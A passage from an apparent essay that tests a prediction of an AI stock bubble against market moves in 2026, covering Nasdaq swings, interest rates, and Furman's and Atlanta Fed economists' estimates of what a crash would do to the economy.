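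The Nasdaq was slightly down a month after the 2026 Super Bowl but rose later. It closed at a record high in September (The Straits Times, *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat*, 2026) and set another record on 6 October (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*, 2026).

The Nasdaq Composite then dropped 5.28% on 20 November, losing what remained of its gains for the year, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 14%. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the exchange's largest companies outside finance, was briefly more than 20% below its recent high. According to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026), the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, two broader measures of American shares, ended the day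 more than 10% below their records, and some people on Wall Street called it panic.

The next trading day, the Nasdaq-100 gained more than 6%. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) reports that the index ended the month about 13% below its October peak but up 7.2% for the year. A few days before the month ended, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) said the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008. Swings this large in both directions were also common in 2000. They show that investors disagree about what AI companies are worth, but prices also swing like this in panics that soon pass.

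Some of the causes had little to do with whether AI is profitable. The Business Times lists the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, alongside worries about share prices and the cost of data centers. Huang returned within two weeks, but Nvidia's shares fell another 7.8% on 4 December after it delayed a financial report and senators questioned him about chips reaching China.

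Interest rates were also high, as they had been in 2000. The American government was paying 5.02% a year to borrow for ten years, and investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate again on 9 December. Higher rates lower share prices even without a bubble, especially for companies whose profits are expected far in the future, because investors discount those profits at the higher rate over more years. Higher rates could therefore explain part of the fall in AI shares even if investors had not changed their minds about AI.

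### The debate in late 2026

People who think AI is a bubble have better evidence than they had in February. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, said that OpenAI's two flat months challenge the main assumption behind AI investment, that demand is growing exponentially. Many of the data centers under construction make sense only if demand is growing that fast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI's effect on productivity across the economy was still small and that most companies used AI lightly or not at all.

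Much of the same evidence can also support a more optimistic view. Lango thought demand had probably moved from OpenAI to other companies rather than collapsed, because Anthropic was still growing well. Carollo and colleagues found that AI model companies had grown so fast that they already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. If most businesses barely use AI yet, sales also have plenty of room to grow. The dot-coms could have made the same argument about people who were not yet online. They would have been right that there was room to grow, but most of the later growth went to other companies.

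Anthropic's growth alone doesn't show that AI revenue will rise enough to pay for all the data centers. Its new customers may only be moving from other AI companies, and that switching would raise total revenue much more slowly than is needed to pay for them. Two months of figures from OpenAI are too few to show that demand has stopped growing, especially just after a disappointing product.

A related dispute is about how much damage a crash would do. The economist Jason Furman examined this on 9 November, before the worst of the fall in share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model to estimate how the American economy would have developed without the boom.

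Spending on data centers and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). That is more than the country spent on telephone and fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s. Yet Furman finds that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend came to 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which count as investment but don't add to GDP because they are made abroad.

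The rise in share prices had a larger effect than the construction, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Construction alone had lowered unemployment by about 0.1 points. Seven companies accounted for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value had more than tripled, while the rest of the market had risen by about half.

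Furman then estimated that if companies stopped building data centers and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". Furman warns that this estimate comes from one model, which assumes that a fall simply reverses the effects of a rise, and questions whether it is right. Real crashes often don't simply reverse the booms before them. For example, lenders who lost money on data centers might stop lending to other businesses.

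In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), Mitra and Rapach, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated how much less households would spend if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. They project drops in consumption large enough to affect whether the economy grows or shrinks. For example, if households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar of wealth they lose, a $10 trillion fall in the value of their shares would reduce their spending by $300 billion.

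The two analyses conflict less than they seem to because they start from different events. Furman removes the gains from AI, while Mitra and Rapach assume a fall in the whole market, which could be much bigger if frightened investors sold everything. None of the three predicts when the fall would happen. Furman's result suggests that AI shares could crash without causing a recession in the rest of the economy, which weakens one reason to fear a bubble. Most of the damage after the dot-com crash was also in technology.

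### What "about to burst" would have to mean

Funk and Smith's headline gave neither a date nor a size, so whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a burst.

| Meaning of "about to burst" | Result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI shares peak within about six weeks, as technology shares did in 2000 | Wrong: the Nasdaq set records in September and October |
| OpenAI or Anthropic closes by November | Wrong: both are operating |
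| The Nasdaq falls as far by early January as it had by the end of 2000 | Very unlikely: it would have to drop about 40% in five weeks |
| The Nasdaq falls 40% from its peak before the 2027 game | Undecided, but unlikely |
| The Nasdaq-100 falls 20% from a high | Right, briefly, on 20 November |

The fourth meaning is the test set out earlier for premise 3. The 2027 game is on 14 February, which leaves ten more weeks for AI shares to crash. Measured from the September record, the Nasdaq would have to fall by almost a further third, to about 16,300. The further drop needed would be slightly smaller if measured from the higher October peak.

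The 20% test is too easy to meet. Anyone who counts November 2026 as the burst would have to count April 2025 as well, and the February warnings did not describe a bubble that bursts twice and is still worth more than before. The fall would also have come more than nine months after the commercials, and Pets.com was already closing by that point after its own Super Bowl commercial.

The Nasdaq may be the wrong index for testing the forecast, because it includes many companies that have little to do with AI. Oracle's shareholders have already lost more than three years of gains. But the forecast was about the AI industry as a whole, and Anthropic, one of the two companies Funk and Smith most expected to fail, has just sold shares at four times its February valuation.

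An investor who sold on the eve of the game missed an 18% gain by September. By 4 December the gain had shrunk to 5%, and interest on the cash would have made up much of the difference. Acting on the warning had therefore cost very little by then, but it hadn't helped, whereas in 2000 it would have.

Funk and Smith could still be right about the larger argument. If OpenAI fails in 2028 because it never became profitable, they will have been right that its business didn't work, even though the commercials didn't show that it was about to collapse. A crash before February would not by itself prove them right. If the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply and all shares fell by a third, AI shares would meet the test for reasons unrelated to greater fools. A fall concentrated in AI would be evidence of a burst bubble if investors refused to pay the old prices for much the same expected profits,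 as happened with technology shares in 2000.

Advertisers had bought all the spots for the 2027 game by August 2026, while share prices were still rising toward their autumn records. Networks generally let advertisers announce their own purchases, so it will become clear only closer to the game how many AI companies bought spots. If many did, that would mostly reflect their budgets in summer 2026.
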